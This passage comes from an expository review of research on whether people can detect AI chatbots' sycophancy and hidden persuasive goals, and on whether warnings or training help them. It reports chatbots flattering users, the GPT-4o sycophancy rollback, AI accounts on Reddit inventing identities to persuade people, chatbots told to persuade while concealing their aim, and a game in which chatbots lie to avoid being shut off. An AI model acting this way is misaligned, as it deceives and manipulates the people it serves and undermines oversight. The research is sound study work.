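Participants in an experiment usually talk to a chatbot briefly and never use it again. People who use one every day have more evidence, because they can ask a question twice, try a rival product or remember how the chatbot behaved last month. They also encounter goals that no researcher planted, which makes their reports more realistic but much harder to check.

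### How ChatGPT users catch sycophancy

Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected such reports from r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members. They searched it for 73 keywords and kept 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from July to December 2025, written by 54,014 people. They read selected discussions closely and sorted what users described into themes.

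Many users judged the replies by their wording, such as an opening "Perfect" or "Fantastic", or praise for an ordinary question. One had learned to skip the compliments. That removes the irritation but may not prevent the harm, since Rathje and colleagues found that one-sided facts, rather than validation, made attitudes more extreme.

Other users invented tests:

| Test | What the user does | Sign of sycophancy | Other possible explanation |
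|---|---|---|---|
| Checking against what they know | Proposes a business idea they know to be weak | The model praises it | The model cannot see the flaw |
| Posing as another person | Writes as somebody else, in one case an irrational and hostile character | The model accepts that person's view too | Each account leaves out facts that count against the teller |
| Reversing the framing | Asks the same question with a different slant | The answer follows the slant | Answers vary from one attempt to the next |
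| Comparing models or versions | Gives the same prompt to Claude or Gemini, or recalls an older ChatGPT | Only one of them praises the idea | The other model is too harsh, or the user misremembers |

These tests work because a reply can depend on both the facts and what the user seems to want to hear, and the user cannot tell from a single conversation which one produced it. Posing as the other party to a quarrel keeps the facts the same but reverses what the user seems to want to hear. When users propose an idea they know is bad, they already know what an honest answer would be, so the idea's merit cannot explain any praise. Giving two models the same prompt keeps both the facts and the user's apparent wishes the same, so any consistent difference between the replies must come from the models.

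The earlier example of a quarrel between siblings shows that telling a story from both sides helps a user detect flattery with fewer questions. In that example, the honest adviser judged correctly 80% of the time and the flatterer always agreed. Suppose that exactly one sibling is in the right, and the user tells the story once from each side. An honest adviser would side with both siblings with a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%. A user who started with even odds and saw the adviser side with both should therefore put the chance of a flatterer at about 86%. A user who told only one side would need five agreements in a row to become as sure.

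Real advisers are less consistent. Even Naveed and Fain's objective persona sometimes cleared both parties, so a user who treated one such result as proof of dishonesty would sometimes accuse an honest model.

Noshin and colleagues do not report how many people used each test. A count of posts would not measure the share of users who notice sycophancy, because people who noticed nothing had no reason to post, and not everyone who noticed would post. A thousand complaints could mean that 100,000 people noticed and 1% of them posted, or that 10,000 noticed and 10% posted.

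The researchers also had only users' descriptions of the conversations, so they could not tell correct inferences about a system's goals from mistaken ones. One user wrote that ChatGPT kept reversing itself about dental care, cars and technical specifications, and concluded that it was built to agree with people. The user may have been right, but a model that was unreliable on those subjects would have left the same impression.

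Users who agreed that ChatGPT was sycophantic had noticed the steering, but they disagreed about the reason for it. Many thought OpenAI had designed ChatGPT this way to keep them engaged and subscribing. Others called the sycophancy a side effect of training on human ratings, and some blamed users for rewarding flattery or writing unclear prompts.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

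OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread complaints from users, AI experts and former executives that ChatGPT was praising almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones.

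OpenAI's own tests had missed the problem. The results of its automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It had also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but several were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because the users' reactions were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

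The trial measured approval through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. As in the laboratory experiments on sycophancy, approval was a poor indicator of whether the advice was good.

A small fraction of users could have produced the public outcry, so it does not show that ordinary users are more perceptive than the trial suggested. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if one in 10,000 had complained, that would have been 50,000 people. The change was also large and sudden, so people could compare the new model with the one they had used a few days earlier, which they could not have done if the model had flattered them from the first day.

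OpenAI's early explanation was that several changes together caused the problem by weakening the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One was a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. The forum members who blamed training were closer to the company's account of this episode than those who suspected a deliberate design. But the company has an obvious interest in that account, and it chose to train on users' approval.

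The episode also shows that users' comparisons with older versions can be unreliable. One user quoted by Noshin and colleagues recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became too agreeable. According to OpenAI, the sycophantic version was released in late April and withdrawn within days. The user may have been thinking of the version before the update, or a later version may have been worse, but the user's recollection alone is not enough to tell which.

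### Undisclosed AI accounts on r/changemyview

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran 34 accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. All the accounts posted comments written by language models, and the forum's members, unlike ChatGPT's users, did not know that they were talking to an AI.

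*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports that software generated 16 possible replies to each post and a language model chose one, which the account posted after a random delay. Some replies were tailored to the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model guessed from the person's earlier posts.

The accounts made up personal backgrounds to match their arguments. The forum moderators' announcement, which appears in the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists accounts posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reported that another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter.

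Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments after the moderators released them. Of these, 42.9% claimed some identity for the writer and 64.7% appealed to personal experience, which no language model has. Only 3.9% claimed formal credentials. About three-quarters cited outside sources such as laws or research, whereas earlier studies of the forum found that most human counter-arguments made no claim to authority. A language model labelled the comments, and the researchers found no systematic errors in the 100 identity labels they checked. They did not compare the AI comments with human ones from the same discussions, so the contrast with human writers is approximate.

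Members do not seem to have noticed that AI wrote the comments. According to Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*, the Zurich researchers wrote in their draft that users "never raised concerns" about this possibility. The 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 discussions, so a reader rarely saw two in the same one. People would mainly notice the unusual density of citations and personal testimony by reading many of the comments together. Members could have opened an account's history, which held 46 comments on average, but they would first have needed a reason to look.

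Silence is weak evidence that nobody was suspicious, though. The moderators' announcement assured members that the forum's Rule 3 did not stop them from discussing fake AI accounts under that post, which suggests that members normally expected trouble for raising the subject. And the claim that nobody objected comes from the people who ran the experiment.

Reddit's own systems did better than its readers. *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* (Alpert and Adams, 2025) reports that the company removed 21 of the 34 accounts, although the order of events is unclear. At least some removals came before the public announcement, since the researchers' list for the moderators included accounts that Reddit had already taken down for breaking its terms of service. Reddit said that it had not known about the experiment until afterwards (404 Media, *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against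 Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*), so it could evidently recognise some accounts as fake without knowing who was behind them or why.

The experiment came to light because the researchers disclosed it to the moderators on 17 March 2025, after it had ended, as a step in their approved plan. The moderators complained to the university and told members on 26 April. The university's ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported. An operator with commercial or political aims would have had no such plan to follow, and members might never have found out.

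Many users also said the AI accounts had changed their minds. The forum lets a poster award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view, and the AI accounts received 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about one for every 13, according to The Decoder. Alpert and Adams object that the study had no controls for bots and trolls, so some of the deltas may have come from bots.

The case is an imperfect test of goal inference because everyone who replies on r/changemyview is trying to change the poster's view, so that part of the accounts' goal was never hidden. Members did not notice that they were part of an experiment or that the speaker was a machine with an invented past. Knowing either would probably have changed how much weight they gave to its testimony.

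### Advertisements in commercial assistants

In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot secretly promoted certain books, and fewer than a quarter of shoppers reported bias. Advertising is the closest practice in deployed systems, but AI companies label the advertisements they now describe.

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on its free and low-cost Go plans. By October they had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) promises that every advertisement is labelled "sponsored", appears separately from the answer and has no influence on it. EconoTimes reports that a language model reads the conversation and suggests suitable advertisements, while a separate system writes the reply.

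Other companies handle commercial content in different ways. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reviews their official documents and finds that they are generally cautious, labelling advertisements and keeping them visually separate. Google may place advertisements above or below the AI summaries in its search results and, in some countries, inside them. Microsoft shows them in Copilot's search and answers. Meta's assistant has a shopping mode, and Perplexity lets users buy products directly.

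These advertisements are already common. SE Ranking, a marketing software company, gave ChatGPT about 50,000 shopping-related prompts in July 2026 and saw advertisements on 25.94% of them, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. SE Ranking's earlier figure for Google's AI Mode was 29.45%. Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* describes an audit that used 91 simulated accounts and found that those with lower-income profiles were more likely to see advertisements.

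Much less is known about what users make of the advertisements. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that they had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, but gave no figures. Trust would hold steady if users saw the label and believed that the answer was independent, but also if they never noticed the advertisement or took it for part of the answer. To separate these cases, OpenAI would have to ask users which parts of the screen were paid for, as Amazeen and Wojdynski asked readers of sponsored articles.

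People were wary of advertisements in chatbot replies before they arrived. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) reports an April 2025 survey of 48 people. In it, 56.3% expected such advertisements within a year, but only two people found them acceptable. Some worried that they would trust the AI too much to notice a hidden advertisement. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, and these worries don't show how often people actually miss hidden advertisements.

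Users who know a company's promises may also be relying on outdated information. OpenAI's February announcement still rules out advertisements near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, but Search Engine Journal reports that the company's advertising policy now allows some health and finance advertisements.

A label identifies the paid box, but it cannot prove that the answer above it is independent of the advertiser. If ChatGPT recommends a meal kit and an advertisement for the same brand appears below, a user might suspect that the recommendation was paid for. The system may equally have picked the advertisement because the conversation was about meal kits. Outsiders could investigate by asking the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and counting how often the answers favour the advertisers. They would need to make sure that both groups used the same model,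 and to repeat the questions many times to distinguish a small bias from ordinary variation.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format in which users who click on an advertisement can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. Users know who is paying for the agent, as they would on an airline's own website, but they still have to work out whether the business wants to sell them a particular product, collect their details or keep them from asking for a refund.

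## What happens when people are warned

Users of a sponsored agent would not have to guess its aims if someone told them. A warning could say generally that chatbots may try to persuade people, or it could state a particular chatbot's goal, which is called an intent disclosure. Experiments from 2026 seem to conflict on whether warnings help. Warnings roughly halved the influence of chatbots that argued about politics, but had no reliable effect on the influence of a chatbot that flattered people about their own quarrels.

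### Warnings about human persuaders

Psychologists have tested warnings of this kind since the early 1960s. *Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) pooled experiments in which people learned that someone was about to argue against their views. Seventeen studies measured attitudes after the argument. In all but one, warned people moved less towards the speaker's position than unwarned people who received the same message. The average difference across all 17 was 0.38 standard deviations.

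The warnings weakened the message's effect but did not eliminate it. In the seven studies that also included people who received neither a warning nor a message, warned people ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position than that group. Warnings that mentioned only an intent to persuade produced about as much resistance (0.45) as warnings that gave the topic and the speaker's position (0.42).

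Warnings seem to work by making people think of arguments for their own side. A warning produced strong resistance (0.92) when the topic affected people directly, such as an exam their university was about to introduce, but almost none (0.01) when the topic was remote. The effect also disappeared when experimenters distracted people between the warning and the message. A warning may therefore do little for a user who reads it and then concentrates on planning a trip.

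The result also depends on when attitudes are measured. After the warning but before the message, people on average moved towards the speaker's position, especially if they expected an expert. Wood and Quinn suggest that people shifted early to avoid feeling gullible later. The shift disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message.

Nearly all of this research concerns messages that people disagreed with. In four studies, people expected a message on their own side, and the warning had no significant effect, but these studies measured attitudes before any message arrived. Forewarning research therefore provides little evidence about an agent that steers people by agreeing with them.

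### Warnings before a political conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested warnings on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. Participants discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in one experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the other. The chatbot argued against each participant's starting view, or took a random side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

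Some participants first read a general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and may have motives besides informing people. The warning added that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group read the same text plus a specific warning about which way the chatbot would argue.

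Across both experiments, the warnings reduced persuasion by 48.1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 37% to 60%. The reduction was small in absolute terms because the chatbots had not moved people very far. On 100-point scales, the general warning reduced persuasion by 1.8 points in the housing experiment and 3.2 points in the other. The housing measure included a choice between two organisations for a $100 donation, so it covered more than stated opinions.

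The specific warning removed 3.5 points, which suggests that naming the direction of persuasion added almost nothing. But the margin of error on the comparison between the specific and general warnings is about three points either way, nearly as large as the general warning's effect. Little gain was also to be expected, because a chatbot that argues for denser housing reveals its direction in its first reply, so participants soon learned the information in the specific warning. An airline's assistant that recommends a voucher because the customer is short of money reveals much less about its direction.

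A vaguer notice may not work at all. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) asked 2,144 Americans to discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view and remain truthful. One group first read that AI systems may show some bias despite their designers' efforts. Their views shifted about as much as those of people who read no notice.

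Other participants read that ChatGPT's training data might bias it against their political side. This warning reduced persuasion by 23%, or by 28% when it also linked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to the party they opposed. Participants who saw the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which fits Wood and Quinn's account of how warnings work.

### Disclosing the machine and disclosing its aim

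Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required providers of chatbots to ensure that users know they are dealing with an AI. Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr tested the reasoning behind this duty in the week before it took effect, in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. It had instructions to persuade with facts and evidence and to conceal that it was doing so. The chatbot was the same for everyone, and only the notice differed:

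| Notice | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, although 97.8% of the people who saw it remembered it. People already knew they were talking to an AI, since at least 98% of each group said they had talked to an AI chatbot. Nearly 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

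The intent disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions. People who read it argued back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it. They were not significantly angrier than the others, so they seem to have responded more with scrutiny than with anger.

It is unclear which part of the disclosure caused the effect. The disclosure included the chatbot's position, its method and its instruction to hide its goal, and that instruction might have discredited the chatbot whatever its goal was. All three groups also knew that they were hearing from "a campaign promoting this policy", so even people without a disclosure had some reason to suspect that the chatbot had a goal. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose policies on which people had been easy to persuade in an earlier experiment, and they caution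 that the effect could fade once users get used to such notices.

Disclosing an aim does not always help this much. In the bookshop run by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did not reliably change how many shoppers chose a sponsored book.

### Warnings about flattery

Legislators have begun to propose warning labels for sycophantic chatbots. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels with 2,610 people, who each discussed a real conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was told to treat the participant's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and the others saw one in a banner that stayed above the chat throughout.

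One banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human" and had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. Another warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". A third added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being. The table shows the effects of the two sycophancy warnings, relative to showing no label, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Sycophancy warning | Warning that also mentioned harm |
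|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's morals | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that they were in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of a sycophantic chatbot but don't protect them from its influence. The evidence for this difference is weaker than it first appears. They count a 0.11 fall in the chatbot's perceived objectivity as an effect, but not a similar fall of 0.09 in people's belief that they were right.

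The researchers had also decided in advance to treat a protective effect as absent only if they could rule out a benefit of 0.15 standard deviations. Of the four results for influence in the table, only the effect of the longer warning on willingness to repair the conflict meets that standard. The other three leave room for a small benefit.

A large benefit from either warning is unlikely. In earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their own conflict with a flattering model were about one point more certain that they were right, on a seven-point scale, than people whose model judged against them. If the standard deviation was about two points, a warning that removed half of this difference would have had an effect of about 0.26 standard deviations. The results for both warnings rule out effects above about 0.20. But flattery would probably have a smaller effect when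 compared with an impartial chatbot, which the experiment on labels did not include, and a warning could have removed half of that smaller effect without the researchers detecting the change.

Warnings about sycophancy seem to do no better in political conversations. Ibrahim and colleagues report that *Inoculating Citizens Against Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Marvel and Ju, 2026) found that labels did not reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy causes.

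Even when a chatbot doesn't flatter people, their opinion of it may not match its influence on them. In *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a chatbot secretly adapted its persuasion to signals from the user's body. After learning this, participants rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but the direction in which their attitudes moved did not change. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so participants may have rated the chatbot lower simply because they had tired of it.

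### Why warnings did better against arguments than against flattery

The conflict between these studies is smaller than the percentages suggest. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 0.25 standard deviations, while the longer sycophancy warning reduced people's belief that they were right by 0.09. The margins of error overlap slightly. Some of the difference may come from the strength of the notices, since a banner warning that a chatbot may agree with its users is much milder than a card quoting its secret instructions.

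Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery is harder to discount than misinformation because it concerns people's view of themselves rather than the outside world. They cite research on human flattery, which can influence people who recognise it as insincere. Marvel and Ju's result suggests this isn't the whole explanation, because the warnings also failed for politics, which is part of the outside world. But their result isn't decisive, because overconfidence is partly a belief about one's own judgement.

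The results fit better with a difference between chatbots that argue with people and chatbots that validate them. If a warning makes people defend the view they already hold, they will resist a chatbot that attacks it and agree with one that shares it. Orchinik and Rand's chatbots mostly argued against what participants believed, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's always did. The sycophancy warnings also didn't change how understood and cared for people felt, so any influence that worked through those feelings would have remained.

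One result fits this explanation less well. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the effect of their disclosure on how much people argued back depended on how much they had already supported the policy. If a warning only made people defend their own side, those who already supported the policy should have had little reason to argue more.

It may also matter whether a warning mentions a motive. This would explain why the AI labels failed, and why DiGiuseppe and Robison's notice about unintended bias had no effect. The sycophancy warnings likewise described a habit of the chatbot without mentioning anyone who stood to gain from it. People don't need to know the actual motive, since Orchinik and Rand's general warning worked even though it mentioned only that models can have one. But knowing the motive isn't always enough, as the bookshop's customers showed.

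People who are warned that a chatbot may flatter them also have to decide which of its replies are flattery. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, even the informed user sometimes couldn't tell.

The existing data can separate only some of these explanations. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr randomly assigned the notices and kept the chatbot the same, so their experiment shows that disclosing the chatbot's aim has an effect that disclosing that it is a machine does not. DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that a warning about bias against one's own side has more effect than a notice about bias in general.

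No comparable experiment tests whether a warning works differently against argument than against validation, or for claims about the world than for people's views of themselves. Both comparisons rely on separate studies that used different models, topics, warnings and measures. One experiment could test both by having a chatbot either agree or disagree with each user, about either a political question or one of the user's own quarrels, and showing the same warning to half of the users in each group.

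### More suspicion or better judgement

A warning that makes people harder to persuade is useful only if they resist agents with hidden goals rather than honest ones. A general warning is the same for both kinds of agent, so it contains no information about which kind a person is talking to. It can help people tell the two apart only by making them read more carefully. Orchinik and Rand's warning could do this, because it mentions one-sided emphasis, which a reader can look for. But it may also make people discount whatever the assistant tells them.

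The experiments described here cannot separate these two effects, because all their chatbots were steering. Orchinik and Rand's warnings did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.8 points out of 100, and they take this as a sign that the warnings had a targeted effect. But people can keep the same opinion of AI in general and still reject sound advice from the assistant they are using. Orchinik and Rand call for research on making people more discerning, not just more sceptical.

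DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment shows that indiscriminate suspicion can make people less likely to accept an accurate correction. Their chatbot's undisclosed goal was to correct a misconception with truthful arguments. Without a warning, 34.4% of people abandoned the misconception completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning about political bias.

The warnings also changed how people judged ChatGPT's bias. Democrats read that ChatGPT might lean right, and Republicans read that it might lean left. After the conversation, both were more likely than unwarned members of their party to say that ChatGPT was biased against their side. The warnings did not change the chatbot's instructions, and the facts in both warnings were true.

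Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT found something similar in 2023, with much less capable chatbots than today's. They described the same chatbot as caring to some people, neutral to others and manipulative to the rest, and people tended to see it as described. A description that changes how people see an agent, regardless of what the agent does, shifts their criterion without improving d′. A warned user who reports manipulation may therefore only be repeating the warning.

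Indiscriminate suspicion does more harm when steering agents are rare. In an invented example, 50 of 1,000 assistants have a harmful hidden goal, and each moves its user's belief 10 points in the wrong direction. The other 950 are honest and each move their user's belief 10 points in the right direction. A warning that halves every assistant's influence prevents 250 points of harm but loses 4,750 points of benefit. It would be worthwhile only if a point of harm mattered more than 19 times as much as a point of benefit. If half of the assistants were harmful, the gains and losses would be equal.

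### A disclosed goal has not been inferred

An accurate intent disclosure avoids this problem if it appears only on agents that have something to disclose. Users can then tell the two kinds of agent apart by looking for the notice, but whoever wrote the notice has made the distinction for them. If an airline's website stated that its assistant was told to promote vouchers, every customer who read the notice could name the goal, including those who would never have inferred it from the conversation.

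The rise in persuasion knowledge that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured shows that people understood and remembered the notice, but not that they could recognise another chatbot that had similar instructions and no notice.

To test whether people can infer an agent's goal, a warning must not reveal that goal. Orchinik and Rand's general warning comes closest, because it raised the possibility of a motive without identifying it. A researcher could show people this warning, have them talk to either an honest assistant or one with a hidden goal, and then ask what the assistant was trying to achieve. The goal would have to be less obvious than winning a political argument, or nearly everyone would name it.

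Intent disclosures also depend on the honesty of operators, who have the least reason to be honest when the goal is harmful. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They suggest borrowing from the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisements to be labeled and to name their sponsors but do not cover chatbots. Even honest operators can disclose only the goals they know about, and a model that learned to flatter during training may do so without any instruction that an operator could disclose. A tool that checks the conversation for signs of manipulation would not need the operator's cooperation, but it would have to infer the goal from the dialogue.

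## Whether the ability can be trained

Training should give people a skill they can use later, without a reminder, on agents they have never met, whereas a warning prepares them for the conversation they are about to have. This matters because an operator who hides an agent's goal is unlikely to warn users. Orchinik and Rand showed people a paragraph just before a political chat and call it an AI literacy intervention, but by this standard it was a warning. The advance briefings that Poonsiriwong and colleagues tried alongside their warning tool are also closer to warnings than to training.

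No published experiment appears to have trained people to infer AI agents' hidden goals and then tested them on new agents. The closest studies taught people about chatbots' mistakes or flattery, or had them practise with a chatbot that might be lying.

### Lessons about mistakes and flattery

The simplest lesson is a short text about how chatbots go wrong. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave such a text to 19 Estonian students in their final year of school. It explained how ChatGPT produces text, showed screenshots of real errors and offered tips for using the chatbot. Students read it for about four minutes. Another 17 students read only a brief introduction to ChatGPT. Both groups then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, and decided whether to accept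 it. Four of the solutions were wrong.

| | Brief introduction | Full lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong solutions | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| Rejected correct solutions | 19.1% | 36.8% |
| d′ calculated from these averages | 0.73 | 0.37 |

The lesson made students more likely to reject both wrong solutions (hits) and correct ones (false alarms), but only the rise in false alarms was statistically significant. Students who read the lesson were more suspicious and, if anything, worse at telling good advice from bad, although 36 students are too few to establish that d′, the measure of that ability, fell.

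Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson put students off ChatGPT in general, because students would then have rejected more of the wrong solutions too. But students did reject seven percentage points more of them, and such a small study could easily fail to detect a real change of that size. Short lessons do not always backfire, since Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both kinds of error.

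A longer lesson with practice had better results in a French middle school. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for pupils aged roughly 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 116 pupils, 76 of whom had attended the workshop, used a chatbot to solve six science problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of these prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

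Pupils who accepted an incomplete prompt could still make up for it by asking a follow-up question. Those from the workshop did so 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. The workshop group also judged the chatbot's answers more accurately and scored slightly higher on the problems (11.4 out of 20, against 10.3). Their average d′, a measure of how well they told complete prompts from incomplete ones, was 0.53 against 0.28, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.15). Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly helped pupils act on problems they had noticed.

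The school's timetable determined which classes attended, so the two groups may have differed from the start. The workshop also didn't cover sycophancy, and none of the chatbots had a hidden goal.

Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, came closer by teaching 60 adults about sycophancy and observing their conversations with GPT-4o. Participants ranked items by importance for survival in an emergency, discussed the ranking with the model and submitted a final version. They did this for two scenarios before the lesson and two after. Everyone watched a short video that mentioned sycophancy. A second video gave 28 of them general advice on writing prompts. The other 32 learned to watch for unearned agreement, keep their own assumptions out of the prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence.

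With the specific advice, the odds that GPT-4o repeated a user's wrong item at the same rank were about three-quarters lower than with the general advice. But the model was just as likely as before to include the user's wrong items somewhere in its list, and people's final rankings were no more accurate. Some of the improvement may also be a statistical artefact, because the group with the specific advice started out higher on a related measure of copying, and unusually high scores tend to fall on a second measurement.

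These participants learned to ask questions that give a sycophantic model less to agree with. That could protect someone who never notices the flattery. The researchers did not test whether participants noticed it. Asking neutral questions would help less against an airline's assistant that has been instructed to sell vouchers, because the instruction applies however the customer asks.

### Practice against a chatbot that may be lying

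People who want to get better at recognising hidden goals need to find out when they were right. They seldom find out in ordinary use, because the system prompt stays hidden. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that provides this feedback.

The player questions two chatbots about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from a festival's account. Both run on GPT-4.1 and are told to avoid being shut off, but only one is allowed to lie. It does not have to lie every time, so no single trick question exposes it. The player can ask each chatbot up to four questions before shutting one of them off. The game then reveals which one was allowed to lie, and the player can reread both conversations.

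Visitors to an Italian science festival completed 415 games and picked the right chatbot in 56.6% of them. Because each game had one chatbot of each kind, this percentage is also the AUROC. It corresponds to a d′ of about 0.24, close to the d′ for people trying to detect lies told by other people.

The chatbots' replies contained cues that players could have learned to use. The chatbot with permission to lie hedged in 29.8% of its replies, compared with 16.6% for the truthful one, and asked the player questions in return three times as often. A simple statistical model using such features identified the right chatbot 75.6% of the time. Players relied on other methods. In 37.1% of games they accused a chatbot outright, and they won only 50.6% of those games, compared with 60.2% of the rest, though that difference is borderline and could be due to chance. Players who used all eight questions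 did no better than average.

Candussio and colleagues consider the reveal at the end central to the game's teaching value, but they did not measure whether people improved from one game to the next. Even if players improved, they might have learned only the habits of GPT-4.1 under these instructions. Someone who learns to distrust hedging could do well in the game but badly against a sales assistant that answers every question confidently. Players also didn't have to identify a goal, because they already knew that both chatbots had the goal of staying switched on.

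### Inoculation against manipulation

In 1961, the psychologist William McGuire proposed inoculation theory, which holds that people can be trained to resist persuasion much as they can be vaccinated against a disease. They meet a weakened form of an argument and learn how to refute it. Meeting the argument makes them realise that they could be influenced, which motivates them to defend themselves, and learning the refutation shows them how.

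Researchers now use inoculation, also called prebunking, against misinformation. Some lessons refute a particular false claim in advance. Others teach people to recognize a technique that can be used with many claims, such as using frightening language to stop people thinking. In the online game *Bad News*, for instance, players spread comically exaggerated misinformation to learn how it works. Lessons about techniques are more relevant to chatbots, because nobody can list in advance every goal that an operator might choose.

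Komissarov (2026), in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation*, proposes inoculating people against chatbots' flattery and false authority, and argues that people learn more from being fooled by a chatbot than from only hearing that it can happen. In one of Komissarov's courses, a chatbot praised a student's statistical method but missed a basic error that a classmate spotted at once. The student then made a habit of asking "what's wrong with this approach?" before asking for approval. The course had no control group, and Komissarov describes the theory as untested for AI.

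Komissarov also points out that McGuire wanted to protect beliefs people already held, whereas AI users need to learn when to trust an assistant. Inoculation would therefore have to make them better at telling what is trustworthy from what is not, and misinformation researchers disagree about whether it does.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with *Bad News* and a similar game, and found that players became more likely to call any news item false but no better at telling true items from false ones. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reached the opposite conclusion from a larger set of 33 experiments with 37,025 people. Both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news, without making them more suspicious overall.

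This is the strongest evidence that a brief lesson can teach people to distinguish misinformation from reliable information. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, says its main weakness is that all 33 experiments come from the research group that promotes inoculation. If the group's examples of misinformation were unrealistically easy to recognise, adding more experiments would not correct the problem. Stafford also notes that an independent study in 2024 found that people were more sceptical after inoculation but no better at distinguishing the two.

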